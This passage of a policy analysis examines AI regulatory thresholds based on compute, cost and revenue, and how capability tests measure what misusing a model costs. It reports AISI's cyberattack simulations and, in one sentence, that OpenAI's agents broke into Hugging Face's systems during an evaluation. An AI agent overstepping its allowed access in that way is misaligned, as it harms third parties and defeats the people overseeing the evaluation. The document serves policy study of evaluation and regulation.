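California has written three AI definitions based on training compute or cost. Two were in versions of SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The third is in SB 53, enacted a year later, which defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses the same threshold, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A US export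 rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the Commerce Department announced that May that it was rescinding the rule.

| Definition | Compute threshold | Role of cost or revenue | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, May 2024 text | Over 10^26, or enough to match the 2024 performance of such a model | None | Replaced by the final text |
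| SB 1047, final text | Over 10^26; for fine-tuning a covered model, at least 3×10^25 | Added condition: over $100 million, or over $10 million for fine-tuning | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | No training-cost test; revenue over $500 million adds duties | In effect |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 | No training-cost test; revenue of $500 million adds duties | Enacted, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
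| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 creates a presumption; for modifying a model, over a third of its original training compute | None | In effect |
| US export rule on model weights | Over 10^26 | None | Rescinded |

Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company takes on a provider's duties if it modifies someone else's model using more than a third of the computation that went into the original. SB 1047's final text set a similar cutoff at 3×10^25 operations, which is 30 per cent of 10^26, and called models with smaller changes "covered model derivatives". SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to pass its threshold, so a company that lightly fine-tunes another developer's model does not become one.

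None of these rules treats a cheap modification as a new covered model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. A person who fine-tunes a model to remove its safeguards would therefore stay far below a limit of 30 per cent.

### The cost of making a model and the cost of misusing it

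All these thresholds measure the resources needed to make a model, but misuse depends on the cost of using it. The first section's formula, F/n + c/p, includes what an attacker pays to convert the model and run it. It excludes the cost of training because the developer has already paid it.

Suppose a developer spends $150 million training an open-weight model that an attacker can use to get a harmful result for $400. A year later, a second developer trains an equally capable model for $15 million and also releases it openly. An attacker can still get the result for $400, or for less if the second model is smaller and cheaper to run. A law with a training-cost threshold of $100 million would cover only the first model.

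Training compute doesn't reliably indicate the price of an attempt. Pistillo and Villalobos explain that if developers choose the most efficient balance of model size and training data, the compute needed for each request grows roughly with the square root of training compute. A model trained with 100 times as much compute would then cost about ten times as much per attempt, so its cost per success would be lower only if it succeeded more than ten times as often. But the larger model may be an attacker's only option for a task that the smaller model cannot do at all, which is the main reason to watch large models closely.

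### How SB 1047's cost floor narrowed its coverage

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares the two versions of SB 1047. Under the May 2024 text, a model trained with less than 10^26 operations could still qualify if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model above that threshold. This would have covered later models that reached the same performance more efficiently. After critics objected that the bill would stifle innovation, the legislature removed this alternative and added a requirement that the computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began.

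The effect of this change depends on the price of computing. Suppose a chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Training a model with 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. If prices fall by 30 per cent a year, the same run a year later costs about $97 million, so a model trained then is not covered.

The bill used prices at the start of training, so a covered model would have stayed covered even if prices later fell. But a developer who waited a year could have trained an identical model that the bill did not cover.

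The next table continues the example. For the May text, it uses an estimate reported in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that every nine months of improvements in algorithms has the same effect as doubling the available computation.

| Years after the start | Cost of 10^26 operations | Smallest covered model, May text | Smallest covered model, final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $139 million | 10^26 | 10^26 |
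| 1 | $97 million | 4×10^25 | 1.03×10^26 |
| 2 | $68 million | 1.6×10^25 | 1.5×10^26 |
| 3 | $48 million | 6.3×10^24 | 2.1×10^26 |

After three years, a model would need more than 30 times as much training compute to be covered by the final text as by the May text. The table assumes that the final text's 10^26 threshold stays the same, although a state agency could have changed it from 2027. Only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold.

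The narrowing may have been reasonable. The developers of the most advanced models have kept increasing the size of their training runs, so SB 1047's cost floor would probably still have covered them. It would have exempted companies that reached the same level later and more cheaply, which are often the smaller firms that legislators want to protect. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when more companies can afford to train one like it. US officials had to raise the MTOPS limit on computer exports themselves as computers improved, whereas SB 1047's floor would have exempted more models automatically, without anyone having to justify the change.

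The floor might also have had an effect from the start. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* puts the cost of training above 10^26 operations at more than $100 million at the time. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimate about $70 million, assuming a chip price of $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic. At that cost, a model just above 10^26 operations would have been exempt from the start.

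Most of the gap between $139 million and $70 million comes from how much useful work each chip does. Heim and Koessler's figures imply about 7×10^14 useful operations a second, compared with 4×10^14 in the example above. Cloud companies usually charge for chips by the hour, so a developer that used its chips more efficiently could report a lower cost for the same computation. SB 1047 left it to the developer to assess the cost reasonably.

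New York at first copied the cost condition. The original RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The 2026 amendment removed the condition, so neither state's law now has one.

### Which costs count

A cost threshold also needs rules about which spending to include. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) points out that this figure excludes the cost of R1, a more powerful model that DeepSeek used to improve V3.

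*To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) estimates that the final training run for another DeepSeek model, a version of Meta's Llama, probably cost less than $1,000. With all of Meta's and DeepSeek's related research and development included, the estimate is closer to $1 billion. The paper gives little explanation of how it reached either figure, but the two differ by a factor of about a million, so almost any cost threshold could include or exclude the model depending on the accounting rules.

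Casper and colleagues propose that developers count everything they spend on the technical work of a project, including preparing data, training other models to help with the main one, and training runs they later discard. Developers would not count staff costs or hardware purchases. They could use reasonable estimates, but would have to justify them in an itemised report that someone else could audit.

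Casper and colleagues would exempt two kinds of cost. The first is the cost of resources that other people have made openly available, partly because a developer often cannot find out what those cost. This exemption would let a developer build on a powerful open-weight model and count only the cost of its own additions, so they suggest that regulators may want a separate rule for this case, as SB 1047 had. They would also let regulators count the cost of anything the same developer had recently released, for example within the previous six months. Otherwise, a company could publish a half-finished model and then exclude its cost.

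The second exemption is for work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. A developer should not face extra regulation because it spent more on safety. But the same training can make a model both safer and more useful, so Casper and colleagues would require developers to show that the work did not also improve the model's capabilities.

They also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, with a model covered if it exceeds either one. SB 1047's final text required a model to exceed both. A developer can buy training examples written by people, which are expensive but need no computation, or have a machine generate them, which is cheaper but needs a lot of computation. A developer could therefore avoid a law that requires both thresholds by staying below just one, but would have to stay below both if either were enough. An either-threshold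 law will also cover more projects that pose little danger, such as one that spends heavily on specialised human data.

The accounting rules affect how many models a law covers, so it matters who proposes them. Schreier works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger AI regulation, and the institute funds fellowships for Casper and Bailey. They criticise rules from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large developers, which would not count discarded work. Each side's proposal fits its interests, but Casper and colleagues are right that a narrow count gives developers a reason to move spending into whatever is not counted.

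Current laws also differ on which computation counts toward the total. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training through feedback on the model's outputs) or other material modification by the developer. The EU AI Act also counts computation used to generate training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, because other companies may fine-tune the same model many times and would have to recalculate the total each time.

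They acknowledge that later improvements can have the same effect as 5 to 20 times more training compute. But fine-tuning usually uses only around 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, so including it in the total would still miss most of this effect. This argument has weakened since 2024, as developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning.

### Reaching the same capability with less training

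Even a perfect count of training compute would miss some capable models. Pistillo and Villalobos describe several ways developers can get more capability from less training. Their proposals, written while Executive Order 14110 was still in force, concern its 10^26 threshold and the EU's 10^25.

Distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". A developer could keep the teacher private and release only the student. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar ways of reusing a model can reduce the computation needed by up to about a factor of ten. They propose covering any student whose teacher was above the threshold, or dividing the threshold by ten for models made this way.

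A tenfold reduction in computation from distillation is probably too high an estimate for most cases. Some of the evidence for it concerns students that are much smaller than their teachers, and a smaller student is not always as capable. In one comparison of models with the same performance, distillation saved 60 per cent of the computation, a factor of 2.5. That is still enough to bring a model of 2×10^26 operations down to 8×10^25, below the state thresholds.

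Distillation matters particularly for misuse because it makes a model cheaper to train and run. The lower training cost exempts the model under a cost floor, while the lower running cost makes each attempt cheaper for an attacker. The original RAISE Act addressed this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. The final version leaves distilled models out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A distilled model could presumably still qualify if its own training used more than 10^26 operations.

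Developers can also enlarge a model they have already trained and train mainly the new parts. Pistillo and Villalobos report that this saves between 20 and 76 per cent of the computation. For models made this way, they suggest thresholds of 5×10^25 operations in the United States and 5×10^24 in the EU, or lower if regulators want to account for the largest savings.

Fine-tuning raises a different problem, because very extensive fine-tuning amounts to further general training. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning compute once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. They base this on a published formula relating training compute to prediction errors, from which they estimate that a detectable improvement takes 14.4 per cent more compute. This is a reasonable way to recognise general retraining, but it is much less suitable for recognising when a model has gained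 a dangerous skill. They acknowledge that fine-tuning can greatly improve performance on narrow tasks, and all their examples of this used less than 10 per cent of the original training compute.

The last method is to use more computation during inference, for example by having the model produce many answers and choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal computation on each request can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. For mathematics and programming, using 100,000 to a million times the normal amount can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase. They propose converting this extra inference into an equivalent amount of training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations that used 1,000 times the normal inference per request would count as one trained with 10^26.

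They doubt that many developers would use this method to avoid regulation, because it makes every request expensive. This reasoning holds for a company with millions of customers, but not for an attacker who needs to succeed only once. If a normal request costs a tenth of a cent, one that uses 1,000 times as much computation costs a dollar. With an open-weight model, the attacker also decides how much to spend, possibly years after the developer has worked out whether the law applies. A regulator could base the conversion on an assumed maximum budget, but would then have to consider again who the user is.

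### How many models the thresholds will cover

A fixed threshold covers more models as training runs grow. By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 operations and two had passed 10^26, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). The paper forecasts later totals by projecting how much computation the industry will use for AI, estimating the share that will go to training, and dividing that share among models of different sizes. The ranges in brackets are the forecasts' 90 per cent intervals.

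| End of year | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

In the median forecast, the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations more than triples between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. But the number of models released each year with at least a tenth of the largest model's training compute stays at about 15.

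These counts do not match the number of models that any law covers, because they include models released only in other jurisdictions, and image or video generators that the EU may not regard as general-purpose. They also leave out companies that modify existing models, though those companies could have legal duties too. The median forecasts are probably somewhat low, because the underlying database includes only models notable for reasons such as wide use or high training cost.

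Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every historical count fell within their intervals. They had used data from those same years to build the method, so this result is weaker support than it appears.

The forecasts still show why SB 1047's cost floor appealed to legislators. On the median forecast, a regulator using only the 10^26 threshold could have to oversee 23 more models in 2027 and another 34 in 2028. As computing gets cheaper, some of these models may come from developers with much less money than the first developers covered. Besides a cost floor, the possible responses are to hire more staff, raise the threshold or reduce the duties. SB 53 already has light duties for developers below its revenue threshold, so growing coverage does less harm than it would under a licensing law.

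### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is only a crude proxy for risk, but they defend compute thresholds as an initial filter because compute is cheap to measure and developers can estimate it before training. Companies that rent out computing power can also help verify it without seeing a developer's private data or designs.

They therefore recommend that the duties a measure triggers depend on how good the measure is. Exceeding a compute threshold should trigger reports and tests, and the test results should decide which safeguards a model needs. This answers many of the objections to compute thresholds, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some unnecessary testing, but the law doesn't stop anyone from using the model. However, dangerous models below the threshold still go untested.

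SB 53 partly follows this approach. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report serious safety incidents. A large frontier developer, with revenue above $500 million, must also publish a framework that sets capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, and summarise its assessments of that risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model could contribute to such harm by giving "expert-level assistance" in making a biological weapon.

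But the law leaves the developer to decide when a model is capable enough to pose such a risk. It does limit what the developer can use as a baseline. The definition excludes risks from information that the public can already find in a similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot use this exclusion merely because a rival's model gives the same answer.

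Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a newsletter article, objects to compute thresholds because computation is an expense that developers try to reduce even without regulation. A threshold gives them another reason to do so. By contrast, most banks still want to grow when banking law depends on their size. As an example of reduced computation, the article cites a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year later with roughly one eighteenth as many parameters.

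Heim and Koessler reply that a developer using a given method cannot reduce training compute without making the model less capable. They regard better algorithms as gradual progress rather than evasion. Their argument is persuasive about developers' motives, but it doesn't help a regulator, because an efficient model can be just as dangerous whether or not its developer was trying to avoid the law.

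The article also describes a dilemma over where to set the threshold. If regulators keep raising it, they cover only the largest companies, while smaller ones reach the same capabilities with less computation. If they leave it at 10^26, it eventually covers much of the industry. The article argues for dropping compute thresholds as a way to regulate models but accepts reporting requirements for the largest training runs. Heim and Koessler also want the threshold to lead mainly to reporting and testing, so the two positions are closer than the article's title suggests. They differ more on what should follow, because the article recommends voluntary standards and changes to existing law.

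Newsom raised a broader objection when he vetoed SB 1047. In the message quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, he described the debate as a choice between setting a threshold based on cost and computation and evaluating "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He nevertheless signed SB 53, which has a threshold of 10^26 operations. The two decisions are easier to reconcile if how demanding a law's duties are matters more than its threshold. The California Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and focused on transparency.

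### Revenue as an alternative

Appenzeller and Perault would replace cost and compute thresholds with one based on a company's revenue. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and would benefit if those start-ups were exempt from regulation.

Their strongest argument is that, in practice, a company's revenue is much easier to establish than a model's cost. Several companies may contribute to one model, so it can be impossible to say what it cost or who paid for it. If one company spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that another spent $40 million training, the cost could reasonably be put at $10 million or $50 million. Revenue also gives some indication of whether a company can afford lawyers and auditors. Training cost is a less reliable guide to this, because a start-up may spend $100 million of its investors' money on training before it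 has sold anything.

But revenue measures a developer's ability to pay for safety work rather than the danger its model poses. A well-funded laboratory could train one of the world's most capable models before it has many customers, and a company that gives its model away may never earn much from it. Waiting for revenue to pass the threshold is also riskiest with open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall the weights once they are released.

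A revenue threshold can also be set too low or too high. Appenzeller and Perault mention a Colorado threshold of $5 million, which they consider too low because it would cover many start-ups. They also mention a Texas proposal with a threshold of $100 billion, which would exempt a company with $90 billion in annual revenue even though it could afford to test its models.

California and New York use revenue alongside compute. According to a 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in response to opposition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that New York then replaced its earlier test for large developers with the same $500 million threshold.

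Combining the two measures is better than using revenue alone, because every developer above 10^26 operations has at least some duties. But under SB 53, a developer with $400 million in revenue can release the weights of a model trained with that much compute without publishing any assessment of catastrophic risk. The California legislature seems to have been aware of this problem, since it wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

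## What it costs to get a usable result from an AI model

Several organisations that test AI models now publish their budgets along with their scores, providing real measurements for parts of the first section's formula for the cost per success, F/n + c/p. The same model's score can vary greatly with the budget, the surrounding software, the required reliability and the user. Some of the clearest figures come from mathematics and puzzles, where testers can publish every detail without helping an attacker.

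### Two solutions or five

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and 652 were still unsolved in August 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI built a test from 68 of these that the mathematician Thomas Bloom considered both significant and difficult. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The model had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so confirming a success cost almost nothing, which is unusual.

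Of the five models tested, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any problems. It solved two, one for $218 and the other for $247. Its whole run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solved problem with failures included.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Across all attempts it solved five problems.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
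|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| The other 63 | 0 of 172 | None |

Every success on problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so the original limit would have cut those attempts short. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

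A developer could quote the $44,000 to show that such results are expensive, and a critic could quote the $47 to show the opposite. The lower figure applies only to someone who already knows that Astra can solve problem 74. Someone who starts with the whole list also pays for 172 failures. But once one person announces which problem the model can solve, everyone else can go straight to it. For a harmful task, the cost could differ just as widely between the first attacker and later ones.

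Every unsuccessful attempt in the original test ran out of budget, so a score of zero shows only that the model found no proof for $300. If the 68 problems were a random sample of similar ones, a score of zero would still be compatible with a success rate of up to about 4 per cent.

The Lean requirement probably lowers the scores too. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof in ordinary language, and translating that proof into Lean took 1.2 million lines of code. A mathematician willing to read the original proof would have had a usable result long before the translation was finished. A legal test must also specify what counts as success, since a criminal may be content with something that works most of the time and that nobody has verified.

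Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. A finding in September that these problems were mostly out of reach would have needed revising within two months.

### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how few actions a model needs compared with people, so it is not a success rate and cannot replace p in the formula. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two scores for Astra on the same day in September 2026, 62.7 per cent with one set-up and 99.9 per cent with the other.

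The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The other uses features, designed by OpenAI for its own models, that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports these results among those for several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | OpenAI's features |
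|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but the gap is still 36 points when both runs use maximum effort. The set-up with OpenAI's features was also cheaper at every effort level, and the model scored higher in it with no reasoning effort than in the standard set-up with maximum effort.

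OpenAI had complained about the standard set-up in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games while producing about a sixth as much output. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support OpenAI's claim that the settings matter.

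Any customer can switch these settings on, so the conversion cost, F, is close to zero. A test of a dangerous capability that left them off would understate what an ordinary user gets. The standard set-up is still useful because it treats every developer's model alike. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the standard set-up. Officials could make the same mistake, with legal effects, when they compare a model with the most advanced ones under the EU AI Act, so they would need benchmark results from equivalent set-ups.

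### Half the time or four times in five

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs for the task. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model can work on its own.

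Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50 per cent horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only about 1 hour 10 minutes. Under a legal rule, the same model could therefore count as capable of tasks that take about 12 hours or only of tasks that take little more than an hour, depending on the reliability the rule requires.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula that connects the two figures. If h is the 50 per cent horizon, the horizon for any success rate p is:

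h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two published figures imply that β is about 0.6 for Opus 4.6. On the same curve, its 90 per cent horizon would be around 18 minutes and its 10 per cent horizon about 480 hours. The 480-hour estimate is unreliable because METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

Even the published horizons depend heavily on statistical choices. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and raises their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent. Excluding publicly available tasks reduces Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Under a law covering any model that could complete eight-hour tasks half the time, Opus 4.6 would be covered if the regulator used all of METR's tasks but exempt if it used only the private ones, and either choice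 would be defensible.

METR's results for GPT-5 show that an average success rate can hide tasks that a model never completes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance of success on every task, three attempts would give it an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. With GPT-5's actual split, and assuming even odds on the mixed tasks, that chance would average only about 63 per cent.

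Requiring higher reliability can make a test easier to run. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May. Its 50 per cent horizon is probably at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Very high reliability is harder to test, however, because METR says measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

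### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out whole cyberattacks. One of its simulations, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten.

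A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which finished in six of ten attempts, according to the institute's blog post as quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulation, of an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt in April but gave no price. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the list price of both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 is $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those rates, used here for illustration, 100 million tokens would cost between $1,000 (all input) and $5,000 (all output). The table applies the cost-per-success formula to that range and assumes the same token budget in both months.

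| Version tested | Success rate | Average cost per success | Attempts for a 95% chance | Cost of those attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 3 of 10 | $3,300–$16,700 | 9 | $9,000–$45,000 |
| May | 6 of 10 | $1,700–$8,300 | 4 | $4,000–$20,000 |

The true figures were probably near or below the lower end if Mythos Preview's prices were similar, because an agent mostly rereads its own history, which counts as input, and a run that finishes early doesn't use its whole budget.

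A rule that applied only to models that succeed more often than not on the first attempt would have covered the May version but not the April one. A rule that allowed an attacker $50,000 would have covered both. But ten attempts are too few to say confidently whether a model meets such a threshold. The April version's three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so its average cost per success could have been anywhere from about 1.5 to 15 times the cost of an attempt.

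The result also depends on the token limit. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens and expected further gains beyond that. A chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* shows older models levelling off early, while the newest improve steeply after the first million tokens. A regulator that stopped every test at one million tokens would have spent less but missed most of the difference between the older and newest models.

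The simulation was easier than a real attack in important ways. It had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The columns on repeated attempts would also not apply if the first failed attempt alerted the victim.

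Sceptics have used this gap between tests and real attacks to argue that the danger is exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed its release. This is some evidence that high scores do not lead directly to damage. But the argument predates July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. A benchmark without defenders can overstate what a model would do to a well-defended target, but this does not mean that real companies are safe.

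### Novices in a laboratory

AISI's testers are specialists who know how to get the most out of a model, so their results do not show what a novice could do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with novices in the summer of 2025. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were switched off.

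The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without, but it fell just short of statistical significance.

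Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a moderate reduction in success and more than a doubling. The estimate is also weaker evidence than the planned comparison, because they chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates.

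The formula gives a rough estimate of the labour involved. Participants attended 37 four-hour sessions on average, or 148 hours. Dividing those hours by each group's success rate gives about 2,850 hours of novice time per completed sequence with models and 2,250 without, though one more success in the group with models would have almost closed the gap. Running the models cost very little in comparison. The heaviest user's 1.4 million tokens over eight weeks would cost $70 even at $50 per million. For this kind of task, c consists mostly of people's time and the use of a laboratory, which token prices do not include.

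### Why good test scores did not help more

Hong and colleagues chose these models for their high scores on biology benchmarks, including some on which leading models outperform experts. They suggest that the scores did not carry over to novices partly because experts write the benchmark questions. An expert knows the right terms, notices a wrong answer and can ask a useful follow-up, while a novice may be unable to do any of these.

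The trial records support this explanation. Models often gave wrong answers in the task that required analysing DNA sequences. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the others, but they asked for the correct materials at a similar rate. Two fifths of them never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to copy from a video than to learn from text.

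Using the models more did not predict success in growing cells, so participants apparently needed skill with the models as well as access to them. A four-hour introduction before the trial had not given them enough of that skill. A practicability test differs most from a benchmark in measuring how much of a model's information a particular kind of person can extract and apply, rather than whether the model contains it.

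The trial does not establish that models add little. Because so few participants finished, it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them, far above what they saw. Participants with models also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, so some might have finished with more time.

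Newer models could give a different result. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and got access to GPT-5 only in the second half of the study. Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised biology tools make fewer errors in analysing sequences, which was a weakness in the trial. They also expect people to get better at using AI, and warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

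The trial also made the work easier than it would be in reality, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials or combine the tasks into one project. A person working alone would face those obstacles too, and the trial provides no evidence on whether AI helps with them. Its results are therefore a poor basis for judging a model released in 2026, whether favorably or unfavorably.

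### Choosing the conditions of a capability test

For a practicability test to give a definite answer, its drafter has to set the testing conditions in advance. The budget should reflect what the assumed attacker could spend, including on failed attempts. Evaluators often stop much earlier because they are paying for the evaluation themselves. If a model's score is still rising when the money runs out, as Mythos Preview's was, the regulator should treat that score as a minimum.

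The required reliability should depend on the consequences of failure for the attacker. Someone searching for software flaws on their own computer can fail a hundred times without anyone noticing, so even a 1 per cent success rate may be enough, but someone who gets only one chance at a defended network needs a much higher rate. Applying a single reliability level to all dangerous capabilities, such as METR's 50 per cent, would be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

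Testing the effect of the user takes more people and time than testing any other condition. Hong and colleagues needed 153 people for eight weeks and published their results about six months later, by which time developers had released newer models. A regulator that required such a trial before every release would either delay releases for months or rely on evidence about older models.

It is cheaper to start by testing experts who have the best available set-up. If they cannot get the harmful result within the attacker's budget, novices probably cannot either, and a novice trial is unnecessary. If the experts succeed, the regulator still does not know whether a novice could, and must either pay for a trial or assume the worst in the meantime, as OpenAI does when it cannot rule out a capability level.

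This approach can fail if the experts elicit the model's capabilities poorly. They may not know about a setting that triples the score, or may spend too little on each attempt. A law could reduce that risk by requiring testers to disclose the test conditions along with the result, at least to the regulator. Others can check and improve on a finding like "no success in ten attempts, at 100 million tokens each, with these tools", but not on a bare statement that the model lacks the capability.

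## How falling inference prices change the definitions

A finding such as "no success for $10,000" holds only at the prices on the day of the test. If a newer model succeeds for $1,000 a year later, a rule that covers capabilities costing up to $2,000 starts to apply without any amendment. How soon this happens depends on how fast prices fall, and published estimates of the yearly fall range from less than twofold to 900-fold.

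### What the estimates measure

Most of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Epoch AI took performance levels that leading models had reached on six benchmarks over three years, and tracked the price per million tokens of models that could match them. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other levels, the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest falls were recent, however, and Epoch AI was less sure they would last.

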